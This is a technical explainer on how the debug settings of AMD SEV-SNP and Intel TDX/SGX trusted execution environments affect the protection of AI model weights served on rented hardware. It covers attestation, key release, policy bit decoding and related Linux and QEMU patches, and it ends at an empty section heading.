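# Operator debug access in trusted execution environments and the protection of model weights

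## What memory encryption protects, and from whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including its operator's software. Companies use TEEs to process secrets on computers they do not control. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are one such secret, because anyone who copies them has the model. The processors that provide TEEs also have debug functions, which engineers use to find faults, and some of these functions return the shielded memory in readable form. Anyone who serves a valuable model on somebody else's machines needs to know which of these functions exist, who can switch them on, and how to keep the weights off any machine where one is switched on.

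AI developers commonly serve their models on other people's machines. In April 2026, NVIDIA's Buck reported in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that OpenAI was running ChatGPT on GPUs in Google's cloud, and that Google's Gemini models had entered preview on hardware at customers' sites.

### What the host can read

A rented server usually runs virtual machines, also called guests. A program called the hypervisor creates and runs them. "Host" here means the server's own software and firmware, including the hypervisor, and whoever controls them.

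On an ordinary server, the host has "unlimited access to guest data" (Reshetova and Bilbao, *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*). The guest's operating system translates each program's addresses into what it treats as physical addresses, and the hypervisor then translates those into real locations in the memory chips. The host can therefore look up where it put any page of the guest's memory and read it. It can also read the guest's processor registers, because the processor saves them where the hypervisor can see them each time the guest pauses for the hypervisor to do something. The host can also take a snapshot of the whole guest, and if the weights are in main memory at that moment, the snapshot file contains them.

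Cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and network segmentation. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that these administrative controls don't change the architecture, so an administrator who breaks the rules, or an intruder who takes over the hypervisor, can still read everything.

A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE, using SEV-SNP on AMD processors or TDX on Intel processors. On an AMD chip, a small coprocessor called the secure processor generates a random encryption key for each confidential VM and loads it into the memory controller over a path the hypervisor cannot reach. The controller encrypts data before writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back. Every memory access carries a tag for the VM it came from, and the tag selects the key, so a hypervisor that reads the guest's memory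 gets ciphertext. The processor also encrypts the guest's saved registers and checks a table of page owners so that the host cannot overwrite or swap the guest's pages unnoticed. On Intel processors, Intel-signed software called the TDX module mediates between the host and the confidential VMs.

The host still starts and stops the guest, sets how much memory and processor time it gets, and carries its network and disk traffic. The guest exchanges that traffic through shared pages, which by design are not covered by the memory encryption, so the guest's own software has to encrypt anything secret before putting it there.

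The host may still be able to obtain plaintext from an encrypted guest, because the hardware must be able to decrypt the guest's memory for the guest to run. Memory encryption changes who decides when the hardware does this. That decision depends in part on the debug setting, a flag fixed at launch that controls whether the host may read the protected memory through debug commands. If the flag allows it, the host can request a page and receive plaintext without breaking a cipher or stealing a key.

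### Where the weights are still in plaintext

To run a model, hardware multiplies the model's weights by other numbers, which normally requires the unencrypted values. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), judges them too immature for the scale and speed that serving a model requires. So the weights exist in plaintext somewhere on every machine that serves them.

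The processor encrypts data as it leaves the processor package for the memory chips. Inside the package, the caches and registers hold plaintext, because decrypting on every cache access would be far too slow.

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts weights in GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says it does, but the paper measures speed and assumes the security properties. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says the weights sit in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory as plaintext for as long as the service runs, and access controls keep outsiders from reading them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed NVIDIA's system on an H100, also found that code and data must end up in plaintext in GPU memory. It is safer to plan on the weights being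 in plaintext there. NVIDIA documents an exception, a mode for single Blackwell GPUs in which the chip encrypts its traffic to external video memory. Even in that mode, the GPU decrypts on each read, so code with permission to run on the GPU gets plaintext.

The link between processor and GPU is better protected. A GPU in confidential mode works only alongside a confidential VM. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual transfer, in which the sender encrypts the data and places it in a shared buffer that anyone on the machine can read, and the receiver then decrypts it. Newer processors and GPUs can encrypt the link directly and skip the buffer.

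The weights normally pass through the guest's memory in plaintext on their way to the GPU. Memory encryption is invisible to the guest's software, so the guest's kernel, its model server and any program with administrator rights read memory exactly as they would on an unprotected machine. Gu and colleagues note that the confidential VM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the VM also undermines the GPU's protection.

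Researchers have read or altered protected memory by inserting devices between the processor and memory chips. Asad and colleagues place such physical attacks outside what SEV-SNP is designed to stop. Most side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or cache behaviour, are also outside its scope.

### A running example

A model of one trillion parameters stored at one byte each has 1 TB of weights. Asad and Grunseid's test machine had eight B200 GPUs with 183 GB of usable memory each, or 1,464 GB in all, so the model fits on one machine, with 125 GB of weights on each GPU and 58 GB left for the data of requests in progress. Suppose the company that trained the model rents several of these machines and keeps the weight files in cloud storage, all encrypted with one 256-bit key.

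The encrypted files can be stored almost anywhere, because a thief who copies them gains nothing unless the key later leaks or the cipher fails. Anyone with both the files and the 32-byte key can recover the model.

### Who is who

Five roles matter for what happens to that key.

- The model owner has the rights to the weights and loses most if somebody copies them.
- The serving operator builds and runs the guest, and has to repair it when it breaks.
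- The host owner has the physical servers and runs the hypervisor.
- The hardware maker (AMD, Intel, NVIDIA) designs the chips, signs their firmware and vouches for the keys inside them.
- The key-release authority writes the rules for the key-release service, the program that decides which machines get the key to the weights.

The people who send prompts also have secrets to protect, but they are discussed here only where their data could be exposed by the same route as the weights.

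These are rarely five separate parties. Asad and colleagues observe that the host owner already fills two of the roles. In their threat model, they trust the company not to attack the chips physically but distrust it as the operator of the hypervisor. That split makes sense against a rogue administrator or a remote intruder, but it protects much less against the company acting as a whole, because the management that runs the hypervisor also controls the building.

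In the simplest arrangement, the model owner is also the serving operator and rents bare capacity, as OpenAI does in Buck's example. The host is then an outsider, and only the model owner's staff can log in to the guest. Those staff are still an insider risk, but the model owner can choose them.

When the host owner also serves the model, as cloud companies do when they sell access to other firms' models through their own interfaces, the party that runs the hypervisor may also write the software inside the guest. Hiding memory from the hypervisor achieves little if the same company can put a program in the guest that copies the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make this point about whoever builds the guest's image. They propose source code that every party can inspect and a build process that each can repeat to check that the published binary matches the source.

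When a model runs on a customer's premises, the customer owns the host. The model owner therefore has to trust the customer to keep the hardware physically secure, even though it wants to keep the weights from the customer.

Giving the key-release authority to the wrong party causes more trouble than misplacing any other role. Many model owners would naturally use the key service of the cloud that hosts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account there, finds the encrypted weights in storage, adds himself to the key's access policy, and decrypts the weights without involving a TEE. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, because it runs the service that enforces it. Running the key service on the model owner's own machines removes the cloud company from key release but requires some difficult engineering.

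The same company can design the hardware and operate the servers. Amazon designs the Nitro system that isolates guests on its servers and also runs those servers, so a customer relies on Amazon's claims as both designer and operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such claims hard to verify, though a third party did review Amazon's.

A serving operator can also treat itself as untrusted. Cohere's *Security Model* for its encrypted hosting service lists the company among the parties a customer need not trust, and places the company's own operator tools outside the protected environment. Cohere makes this promise about prompts and responses, but the same layout would also work for weights.

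### From launch to decrypted weights

A model owner cannot see the rented machine, but it can get an attestation report, a hardware-signed statement of what was launched and with which settings. In the example, the key reaches a machine in six steps. The details are AMD's; Intel's version differs mostly in names and in its firmware interface.

1. Launch. The host loads the guest's firmware, kernel and startup files into memory and passes along the launch settings, the debug setting among them.
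2. Measure. The secure processor hashes each page as it goes in, together with the page's address and the hash so far. The final hash is the measurement, which identifies the launched software. A change of one byte, or of the order of two pages, gives a different measurement.
3. Sign. The guest creates a temporary key pair and requests a report. The request has room for 64 bytes of the guest's choice, and the guest puts a hash of its new public key there. The secure processor signs the report with a key that derives from secrets burned into the chip.
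4. Check. The key-release service follows the signature back to AMD's root certificate. It compares the measurement with those the model owner has approved, and it checks the debug setting and the firmware version. A GPU in confidential mode supplies a report of its own, which needs checking too.
5. Release. If everything matches, the service encrypts the 32-byte weight key with the guest's public key and sends it. The host carries the message but cannot open it.
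6. Decrypt. The guest recovers the weight key, decrypts the files, and loads 125 GB onto each GPU.

After the last step, the key-release service can refuse later requests, but it cannot take back a key that the guest already has.

The attestation report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved image contains a backdoor, the measurement will still match and the service will hand over the key. The launch measurement also leaves out whatever the guest loads after it starts, such as files from a disk or programs from the network, unless the measured software checks them. Finally, the report is trustworthy only if the chip's signing secrets stay secret. Asad and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that used only software to extract the root of these secrets from an earlier generation of AMD server chips, which is enough to forge reports for the affected chips.

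### Three kinds of operator access

Operators have legitimate reasons to look inside a trusted execution environment. To find where their confidential machine was losing time, Asad and Grunseid had to turn on the GPU's debug mode, because the protected mode does not provide the fine-grained timings they needed. An operator whose service has slowed by a third at night will want the same kind of access. Such access comes in three kinds, and the defences against them differ.

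With the host debug route, the host issues commands and gets the guest's protected memory back decrypted. The operator needs neither an account on the guest nor cooperation from its software. But the route works only if the debug setting allows it, and on AMD that setting appears in the signed report. A key-release service that checks the report properly can therefore refuse a machine that allows debugging, before any weights are on it.

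Guest access means a login or a tool inside the confidential VM, such as a remote shell, a debugger, or a support agent with administrator rights. The debug setting doesn't affect this access, because the processor decrypts memory for whatever runs in the guest. The attestation report will correctly show debugging as off even when such a tool is present. The model owner can detect the tool from the measurement only if it was part of the launched image and the owner knew what that image contained.

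The guest can also expose the weights through a diagnostic channel, which is any output meant for repair or monitoring, such as logs, metrics, traces, crash dumps, or consoles. The guest's own software copies the data into a shared page or a network connection, so nobody has to enter the guest or decrypt its memory from outside. If the data includes a dump of the model server's memory, it may contain the weights.

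All three can lead to the same loss, so a single term is useful. An equivalent decryption path is any way for a person or program to obtain the weights in plaintext, other than the approved serving code's own use of them. The definition applies whatever the path is for and however trustworthy the people who have it today are. A repair shell with administrator rights counts. Permission to edit the key-release rules also counts, even though it doesn't give access to protected memory, because anyone who has it can approve their own machine to receive the keys.

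A channel's size alone is a poor guide to its danger, because a channel too small to carry the weights in practice can still leak the key that decrypts them. Sending 1 TB of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and somebody may notice. Sending them in crash reports limited to 1 MB would take a million reports. The 32-byte key fits easily in one report, and whoever receives it needs only a copy of the encrypted files to recover the weights.

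## Checking the debug setting on AMD processors

On AMD processors, the host can debug a confidential VM through two commands that the hypervisor sends to the secure processor. One decrypts part of the VM's memory so that the host can read it, and the other writes data chosen by the host into that memory. The debug setting, which allows or forbids both commands, is one bit of the guest's policy, a number that the hypervisor supplies at launch.

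### How the host reads a page

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes SNP_DBG_DECRYPT, the command for reading guest memory. The command takes three physical addresses. One is the address of the guest's context page, where the secure processor keeps its records on that guest, including the policy and the key that encrypts the guest's memory. The other two are the addresses of the 4 KB of guest memory to decrypt and the page that will receive the plaintext.

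Suppose the host owner wants to read a page from a guest that is serving the trillion-parameter model:

1. The hypervisor picks one of its own free pages and hands it to the firmware, the software that runs on the secure processor.
2. The hypervisor sends the command with the three addresses.
3. The firmware checks that the context page is genuine, that the guest is launching or running, and that the memory controller has the guest's key.
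4. The firmware looks up the policy. If the policy forbids debugging, the command fails here with the error POLICY_FAILURE, and the firmware decrypts nothing.
5. The firmware checks that the memory to decrypt belongs to this guest and that the receiving page is one the hypervisor has handed over.
6. The firmware decrypts the 4 KB and writes the plaintext to the receiving page.
7. The hypervisor takes that page back and reads it like any other.

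The plaintext is now in ordinary host memory, and the host can save it to disk or send it anywhere. The host needs little software for this. *crypto* (Roth, 2023), a patch for the Linux driver that passes commands to the secure processor, implements the host's side in 32 lines of code.

Each call returns only 4 KB, but that is enough to obtain a 32-byte weight key if the host knows where the guest keeps it. Otherwise, the host can search the guest's memory, although 1 TB contains about 244 million pages. The command decrypts only the guest's main memory, so it cannot reach the copy of the weights on the GPUs. However, the key and normally the weights pass through main memory on the way there.

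The permission to debug covers only one guest. The firmware rejects a request for memory that belongs to a different guest, so a test guest with debugging on does not expose a production guest on the same server. Debug access also ends when the hypervisor destroys the guest, because the context page then becomes unusable. An engineer therefore has to examine a crashed guest before the hypervisor destroys it.

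### Writing into the guest

SNP_DBG_ENCRYPT writes to the guest's memory instead of reading it. The hypervisor puts plaintext in a page of its own, and the firmware encrypts it with the guest's key and writes the result over 4 KB of the guest's memory. The command takes the same kinds of address and applies the same policy check as the read command. The host must first lock the guest's page so that neither the guest nor the hypervisor can change the page's status while the firmware works on it. Reading doesn't require this lock and works on pages that the guest is using.

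Debuggers need to write to memory because they usually set a breakpoint by overwriting an instruction in the running program. An attacker could use the same command to overwrite part of the model server with code that copies the weights back out of the GPUs. The guest's measurement would not reveal the change, since the firmware completes the measurement before the guest starts. If debugging is on, an approved measurement is therefore weak evidence of what the guest is running, because the host may have replaced the approved software after launch.

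### Older policies use the opposite rule

AMD has released three versions of this technology. SEV encrypts a guest's memory. SEV-ES also encrypts its saved registers, and SEV-SNP adds the table of page owners. Every version has a debug bit in its policy, but setting the bit to 1 forbids debugging in SEV and SEV-ES and allows it in SEV-SNP.

*KVM*, a patch Lendacky posted in March 2025 for the hypervisor built into Linux, handles both rules. It names bit 0 of the older policy SEV_POLICY_NODBG and bit 19 of the SEV-SNP policy SNP_POLICY_DEBUG. The code abandons decryption for an older guest if bit 0 is 1, and for an SEV-SNP guest if bit 19 is 0.

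*AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, part of the manual for QEMU, a program that runs guests on KVM, follows the older rule in its examples for the older guest types, SEV and SEV-ES. Under that rule, setting bit 0 forbids debugging, so the SEV example uses the policy 0x1. The SEV-ES example uses 0x5, which also sets bit 2 to require SEV-ES. Someone who wants SEV-ES but forgets bit 0 will write 0x4, which lets the host debug the guest.

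A checking program that applies the rule for the wrong version can report that debugging is off when it is on, whichever of the two rules it uses. The SEV-SNP policy 0xB0001 allows debugging, but a program written for the older version would find a 1 in bit 0, which in SEV-SNP is part of the minimum firmware version, and report that debugging is forbidden. A program written for SEV-SNP would make the same error with the older policy 0x4, because it would find a 0 in bit 19. The program therefore has to determine which version the policy belongs to before it reads the bit.

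### Reading a policy value

The SEV-SNP policy is 64 bits long. The table shows its layout from revision 1.57 of AMD's specification (January 2025) and uses it to decode two values that differ only in the debug bit.

| Bits | Name | Meaning | 0x30000 | 0xB0000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | ABI_MINOR | Minimum minor version of the firmware interface | 0 | 0 |
| 8–15 | ABI_MAJOR | Minimum major version of the firmware interface | 0 | 0 |
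| 16 | SMT | 1: the processor may run several threads on one core | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | Reserved | Must be 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | MIGRATE_MA | 1: the guest may have a migration agent | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | DEBUG | 1: the host may use the debug commands | **0** | **1** |
| 20 | SINGLE_SOCKET | 1: the guest must stay on one processor socket | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | CXL_ALLOW | 1: the server may have memory or devices attached over CXL | 0 | 0 |
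| 22 | MEM_AES_256_XTS | 1: memory encryption must use AES-256 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 | RAPL_DIS | 1: the server must turn off its RAPL power-limit feature | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | CIPHERTEXT_HIDING_DRAM | 1: the server must have ciphertext hiding on | 0 | 0 |
| 25–63 | Reserved | Must be 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth hexadecimal digit from the right covers bits 16 to 19 of the policy. Multithreading (SMT) adds 1 to this digit, the reserved bit adds 2, the migration agent adds 4 and debugging adds 8. In 0x30000 the digit is 3 (2 + 1), which allows multithreading and forbids debugging. In 0xB0000 it is B, or 11 (8 + 2 + 1), which allows both. A person reading a report needs to check only whether this digit is 8 or more, which means the policy allows debugging. A program can require the bitwise AND of the policy and 0x80000 to be zero.

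Bit 18 also matters because it allows the guest to have a migration agent, a separate confidential VM that helps move the guest to another server. The agent receives the guest's context, which includes the key that encrypts pages the host has swapped out of the guest's memory. Someone who controls both the agent and the host could therefore decrypt those pages without a debug command. AMD counts the agent as part of the software that the guest's owner has to trust, and advises anyone who checks the guest's report to check the agent's as well. A policy of 0x70000 forbids debugging but allows a migration agent, while 0x30000 forbids both.

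### Who chooses the policy and where it goes

In AMD's design, the guest's owner chooses the policy, but only the hypervisor can send the launch commands, so the host has to pass the policy to the firmware. In the running example, the model owner asks for 0x30000 and the host owner's software enters it. QEMU also uses this value by default for SEV-SNP guests, so debugging stays off unless somebody turns it on.

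The hypervisor passes the policy to the firmware with SNP_LAUNCH_START, the command that begins a launch, before it loads any of the guest's pages. The firmware then checks parts of the policy against the machine's configuration. For example, it will not launch a guest whose policy forbids multithreading if the server has multithreading on. It does not check the debug bit this way, because neither value requires a particular configuration. The firmware will launch the guest with either value, and the attestation report shows the model owner which one the host used.

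The firmware stores the policy in the guest's context page. The hypervisor supplies the memory for that page, but the firmware encrypts the contents and protects them against changes. AMD specifies that the policy stays the same for the guest's lifetime, and that the firmware on any server the guest moves to enforces the same policy. A host that launched a guest with debugging off therefore cannot turn it on later unless an attacker defeats the firmware's protection.

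The attestation report stores the policy in eight bytes near the beginning and the measurement in a separate field further down. The measurement covers the loaded pages, including their types and access permissions, but not the policy. The same image therefore has the same measurement whether the host launches it with debugging disabled (0x30000) or enabled (0xB0000). A key-release service that compares only the measurement will send the weight key even to a guest whose memory the host can read.

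In SEV and SEV-ES, unlike SEV-SNP, the launch measurement covers the guest's policy. The secure processor computes it as a keyed hash over the firmware version, the policy, the digest of the loaded data and a random number, using a key it shares with the guest's owner. If the policy has been changed, the measurement does not match the value the owner expects. An engineer who learned on these older versions might reasonably expect the SEV-SNP measurement to cover the policy too.

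Even on the older versions, an owner can defeat the check by relying on the host for the policy value. The QEMU manual notes that a host command, query-sev, returns the policy for use in the calculation. If the host launched the guest with debugging on, query-sev returns that policy, and an owner who copies the value without checking it will compute a matching hash. The owner should instead use the policy it asked for.

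### What happens if the host changes the value

Suppose the model owner asks for 0x30000, but someone working for the host owner launches the approved image with 0xB0000 instead. The guest starts normally and its measurement is correct. When the guest requests an attestation report to get the weight key, the firmware puts 0xB0000 in the report. A key-release service that tests the debug bit will refuse to release the key.

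The host carries the report to the service and could change the B back to a 3 on the way, but the signature covers the whole report, including the policy, so the altered report would fail verification. The host can also configure the firmware to stop signing reports, which leaves only zeros in the signature field. The service has to treat such a report as having failed verification.

The host might instead launch a second guest properly and submit that guest's report. The service would then encrypt the weight key so that only that second guest could decrypt it. The host can also request a report about a guest directly from the firmware, but the firmware fills the field for the guest's own data with zeros, so the host cannot put a public key there.

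If debugging is on, the host could decrypt the page of guest memory that holds the guest's keys for talking to the secure processor. It could then request reports in the guest's name, with any public key it chooses. These reports would not fool a service that checks the policy, because the firmware takes the policy from the context page and the requester cannot change it.

The owner can also have the firmware check the policy at launch. The owner signs an identity block, a small file that contains the expected measurement and policy, and the hypervisor submits it at the end of the launch. The firmware verifies the signature and compares both values with those of the actual launch. A hash of the owner's signing key then appears in the attestation report. Because the block is optional and a dishonest host would leave it out, the key-release service has to look for this hash in the report to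 know that the firmware made the comparison.

Some guests use the key-release service only at the first launch, so a later change to the policy can go unchecked. Such a guest may ask the firmware to derive a key from a secret in the chip, then use that key to encrypt the weight key on disk. After a restart, it derives the same key again without outside help. The guest chooses which facts about itself go into the derivation, and AMD makes the policy optional. If the guest leaves it out, the host can relaunch the same image on the same chip with the policy 0xB0000, which allows debugging. The guest then derives the same key as before, and the host reads it from memory.

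Including the policy in the derivation prevents this, because a guest with a different policy gets a different key. An identity block also helps, because the firmware always includes the owner's signing key, if there is one, in the derivation. The host would then need a block that permits debugging and has the same signing key, and the owner should never sign such a block for this image.

### What the debug commands are for

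AMD's engineers added the commands so that ordinary debugging tools would keep working on encrypted guests. In early 2018, Brijesh Singh of AMD proposed 28 patches to add SEV support to QEMU. One patch connected QEMU's memory-reading functions to the debug commands, so an engineer on the host could use the debugger gdb or QEMU's monitor console on an encrypted guest. The patch did not make this connection if the policy forbade debugging.

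A reviewer, David Alan Gilbert, asked whether somebody who tried to use gdb or the monitor in that case would get an obvious error. Singh (2018), in *sev/i386*, replied that they would get encrypted bytes. This would sometimes cause a visible failure, as when a tool that follows the guest's page tables, which record where each program's memory is, finds nonsense and has trouble printing them. In many other places, QEMU reads memory through functions that make it hard to report an error. An engineer could then spend time studying what looks like corrupted memory before realising that it is intact but encrypted.

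QEMU doesn't seem to include the connection. Its manual, which is recent enough to cover SEV-SNP, states that QEMU does not support the debug commands yet. The Linux kernel does support them for older guests. The Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* describes two commands, KVM_SEV_DBG_DECRYPT and KVM_SEV_DBG_ENCRYPT, that let a program on the host specify a source, a destination and a length. Both return an error if the policy forbids debugging. The three SEV-SNP-specific commands listed on the same page are all for launching guests.

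Only the firmware's check of the policy stops a host owner who is willing to modify the host's software. Missing support in QEMU and the kernel shouldn't count as a protection, because the owner can modify both, and Roth's 32 lines show how little code the kernel needs.

Kernel developers have mostly wanted the commands to diagnose crashes. Roth's example is printing the control block when an SEV-SNP guest exits. The control block is the hypervisor's record of a virtual processor's settings and the reason it last stopped. A crash report for an ordinary guest also includes the saved registers, which show what the processor was doing when it failed. On SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, the host has only an encrypted copy of these registers, which is of little use.

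Lendacky's 2025 patch makes KVM record the guest's policy at launch. When KVM later prints diagnostic information about a failed virtual processor, it checks the recorded policy. If the policy allows debugging, KVM asks the secure processor to decrypt the page of saved registers and writes part of the contents to the host's kernel log. If the policy forbids debugging, KVM skips the registers but still prints the control settings, which the hypervisor could always read. KVM's check only avoids a request that would fail, since the firmware also checks the policy and would refuse to decrypt the page even if a host removed the check from KVM.

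During the review, Lendacky suggested a change so that the decryption would also work while the host is destroying the guest, and the reviewer Sean Christopherson agreed. The original version needed a connection to the secure processor's driver, which the program that ran the guest may have closed by then. The change makes it more likely that an engineer will find a failed guest's registers in the log. The risk for a model owner is that, with debugging on, routine error handling can write plaintext from the guest to the host's logs even if no one is trying to steal it. The code also frees the page of decrypted registers without wiping it, so the values may stay in host memory until something else uses the page.

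### What an operator loses with debugging off

With the debug bit at 0, nobody can inspect the guest's memory or set a breakpoint from the host. A copy of the memory made by the host contains ciphertext, and KVM's crash output lacks the registers. On an SEV-SNP host with standard QEMU, engineers lose less than this suggests, because QEMU never offered most of these functions for encrypted guests. They would probably miss the register dump most. Tools that run inside the guest are unaffected.

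A harder problem is that the operator cannot change the debug setting after launch. If a guest develops a fault after three weeks, nobody can turn debugging on to inspect it. The host would have to launch a new guest with a different policy, and the contents of the old guest's memory would be lost. Leaving debugging on from the start in case of such a fault would expose the weights for the entire three weeks.

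The operator can still launch a separate guest with 0xB0000 and try to reproduce the fault there. The key-release service will correctly withhold the weight key from that guest, so the operator has to use random weights of the same size and shape. This is good enough for many faults in drivers, memory management and networking, which do not depend on the values of the weights. For faults that appear only with the real weights or only under real traffic, the operator needs tools inside the protected guest.

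## Checking the debug setting on Intel processors

Intel has two kinds of trusted execution environment, SGX and TDX, each with its own debug setting. SGX protects part of a program, which Intel calls an enclave, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine (VM). Serving a model on a confidential GPU requires a confidential VM, so the TDX setting is the one to check. SGX still matters because an SGX enclave signs the attestation reports of TDX guests. Its debug rules are also simpler, so they are a good place to start.

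### Debug enclaves in SGX

Whoever creates an enclave sets its DEBUG attribute. According to Intel's *Enclave Code Debug and Profiling*, a chapter of the company's processor manual, a value of 1 makes the enclave a debug enclave. Software outside a debug enclave can read its memory with the instruction EDBGRD and write to it with EDBGWR. Neither instruction works on a production enclave, which has a DEBUG value of 0. Intel (2023) lists both as supervisor instructions, so the host's kernel can run them but an ordinary program cannot.

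According to the manual, Intel's read instruction, *EDBGRD*, returns eight bytes per call in 64-bit mode, so the host needs only four calls to read a 32-byte weight key. The instruction also ignores the access permissions on the enclave's pages.

Memory encryption stays on when DEBUG is set to 1. Replying to a developer named Ofir on Intel's forum, a respondent named Surenthar said that the hardware encrypts debug and non-debug enclaves with the same key, and that the debug bit lifts the access checks for the two debug instructions. Finding ciphertext in the memory chips therefore doesn't show that debugging is off.

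An enclave's measurement does not cover the DEBUG attribute, so a developer can debug an enclave without signing it again. A debug copy and a production copy can therefore have the same measurement. The attribute appears in the enclave's report, where a key-release service can check it.

SGX also uses the DEBUG attribute when it derives keys for sealing, Intel's term for encrypting data that an enclave stores outside itself. The debug and non-debug copies of an enclave therefore get different keys. Intel confirms in a white paper on SGX build settings that neither copy can read data the other has sealed.

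A host that restarts a production enclave with DEBUG set to 1 therefore cannot recover a weight key that the enclave sealed earlier. On SEV-SNP, a guest has this protection only if it includes its policy in the key derivation. Sealing doesn't help if the key-release service sends the weight key to a debug enclave, because the host can read that enclave's memory.

A build's name is a poor guide to its debug setting. The same white paper describes a "pre-release" build, which the compiler optimises like a finished product. According to the text, these enclaves run in debug mode, but a table in the paper lists them as non-debug. A key-release service should rely on the debug attribute in the report.

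### What the host can do to a debuggable TDX guest

The TDX module runs on the server's main processor, in a special mode and a reserved range of memory that the host cannot read. The host manages its guests by calling the module's functions. To create a guest, it normally calls TDH.MNG.INIT with a 64-bit attributes value whose bit 0 is DEBUG. QEMU lets whoever launches the guest set the whole value. As on AMD, the host chooses the setting and the model owner has to check it afterwards.

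Intel (2025), in its base specification for the TDX module, lists what the host can do with each setting:

| What the host can reach | Functions | DEBUG = 0 | DEBUG = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guest's private memory | TDH.MEM.RD, TDH.MEM.WR | No access | Read and write |
| State of its virtual processors, including registers | TDH.VP.RD, TDH.VP.WR | Non-secret parts only | Secret parts too |
| Control data for the whole guest | TDH.MNG.RD, TDH.MNG.WR | No access to secrets | Secret parts too |
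| The tables that map its private memory | TDH.MEM.SEPT.RD | Read | Read |
| Records of which pages belong to it | TDH.PHYMEM.PAGE.RDMD | Read | Read |

When DEBUG is 1, the host can also choose which events interrupt the guest. For example, it can stop the guest whenever a program inside it causes a page fault, and then inspect the registers. Intel calls a debuggable guest "by nature, untrusted", but adds that debugging one guest does not affect the security of production guests on the same machine.

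Like AMD's debug commands, these functions cannot access the copy of the weights in GPU memory, but they let the host read the weight key from main memory or alter the model server.

### Debugging from inside the guest

Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain, or TD, and calls debugging it from the host "off-TD" debugging. "On-TD" debugging uses software inside the guest and works whether DEBUG is 0 or 1. An engineer logged in to a production guest can step through a program one instruction at a time and set breakpoints on its code or data. The TDX module swaps the debug registers whenever control passes between guest and host, which keeps the engineer's breakpoints hidden from the host.

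Someone on another machine can also control an on-TD debugger over an ordinary network connection. This is still guest access, so turning off the host debug route does not stop them from reading the weights.

In the attestation report, a guest open to off-TD debugging has a 1 in bit 0 of its attributes. On-TD debugging leaves that bit at 0, so the model owner has to look for an on-TD debugger in the measurements instead. TDX has one measurement for what the guest contains at launch, and several registers to which the guest's software can add hashes of what it loads later. A debugger installed after launch will appear in those registers only if the guest's software measures it first.

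Some performance tools also need permission from the host. The PERFMON attribute lets the guest use the processor's performance counters. Bits 4 and 6 allow two kinds of profiling while the guest runs, one for scheduling and one for telemetry. Neither gives the host access to the guest's memory, but Intel warns that both may leak information through side channels. All three settings are attributes, so they appear in the report along with DEBUG.

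### Reading an attributes value

A typical production guest running Linux has the attributes value 0x10000000. The only bit set is bit 28, SEPT_VE_DISABLE, which controls how the guest responds to certain memory faults. The same guest with host debugging allowed has the value 0x10000001. The last hexadecimal digit covers bits 0 to 3, so an odd last digit means bit 0 is set and the host can debug the guest.

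Intel processors store the lowest byte of a number first, so in the raw bytes of a report, the production value appears as 00 00 00 10 00 00 00 00 and the debuggable one as 01 00 00 10 00 00 00 00. The debug bit is also in a different position from AMD's. A program that tests bit 19, the correct bit for SEV-SNP, would find a 0 in both Intel values and report that debugging is off even when it is on.

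As with SEV-SNP, the launch measurement does not show whether debugging is enabled. Intel's white paper on TDX lists the attributes among the facts that the report includes but the measurement does not cover.

Testing bit 0 is enough to detect the DEBUG setting. Comparing the whole value with the one the model owner approved is safer, because it also rejects guests that allow profiling or migration to another server, or that set a bit the program's author didn't know about. The last case could matter because Intel keeps revising the interface. Its list of TDX documents shows new editions of several specifications from May and June 2026.

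### A Linux exception for debug guests

Bit 28 involves a trade-off between security and diagnosis. When the host adds private memory to a running guest, the guest has to accept each page before using it. A bug in the guest's kernel, such as a buffer overflow, can cause a fault by making the kernel touch a page it hasn't accepted. A faulty or hostile host can cause the same kind of fault by interfering with the guest's memory mappings, so the guest can't tell from the fault alone whether it has a bug or is under attack.

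If bit 28 is 0, the fault raises an exception that the guest's kernel can try to handle. If bit 28 is 1, the guest stops without running any more of its own code. Linux developers wanted production guests to stop because continuing might help an attacker, so they made the kernel refuse to start unless bit 28 was 1. But a stopped kernel cannot print an error message, so an engineer investigating the crash would find no record of which code touched the page.

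In January 2023, the kernel's maintainers merged *x86/tdx* (Shutemov, 2023), which made an exception for debug guests. If DEBUG is 1, a guest can now start with bit 28 at 0, and the kernel only prints a warning. If the guest then touches private memory it hasn't accepted, the kernel still stops, but it first prints a backtrace, the chain of function calls that led to the fault.

The change gives four possible outcomes:

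| Attributes | DEBUG | Bit 28 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x10000000 | 0 | 1 | Starts normally; a bad access stops it without a trace |
| 0x00000000 | 0 | 0 | Refuses to start |
| 0x10000001 | 1 | 1 | Starts normally; a bad access stops it without a backtrace, but the host can read its memory |
| 0x00000001 | 1 | 0 | Starts with a warning; a bad access produces a backtrace |

To get the backtrace, the operator must therefore both set DEBUG to 1 and clear bit 28. Later kernels can turn these exceptions off from inside the guest if the TDX module allows it, so some production guests may safely have bit 28 at 0.

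The guest's own kernel prints the backtrace without using the host's debug functions. Under this rule, however, the operator has to give those functions access to the guest to get the backtrace. That is acceptable on a test guest with random weights, but on a production guest it would expose the real weights to the host.

### What Google found in 2023

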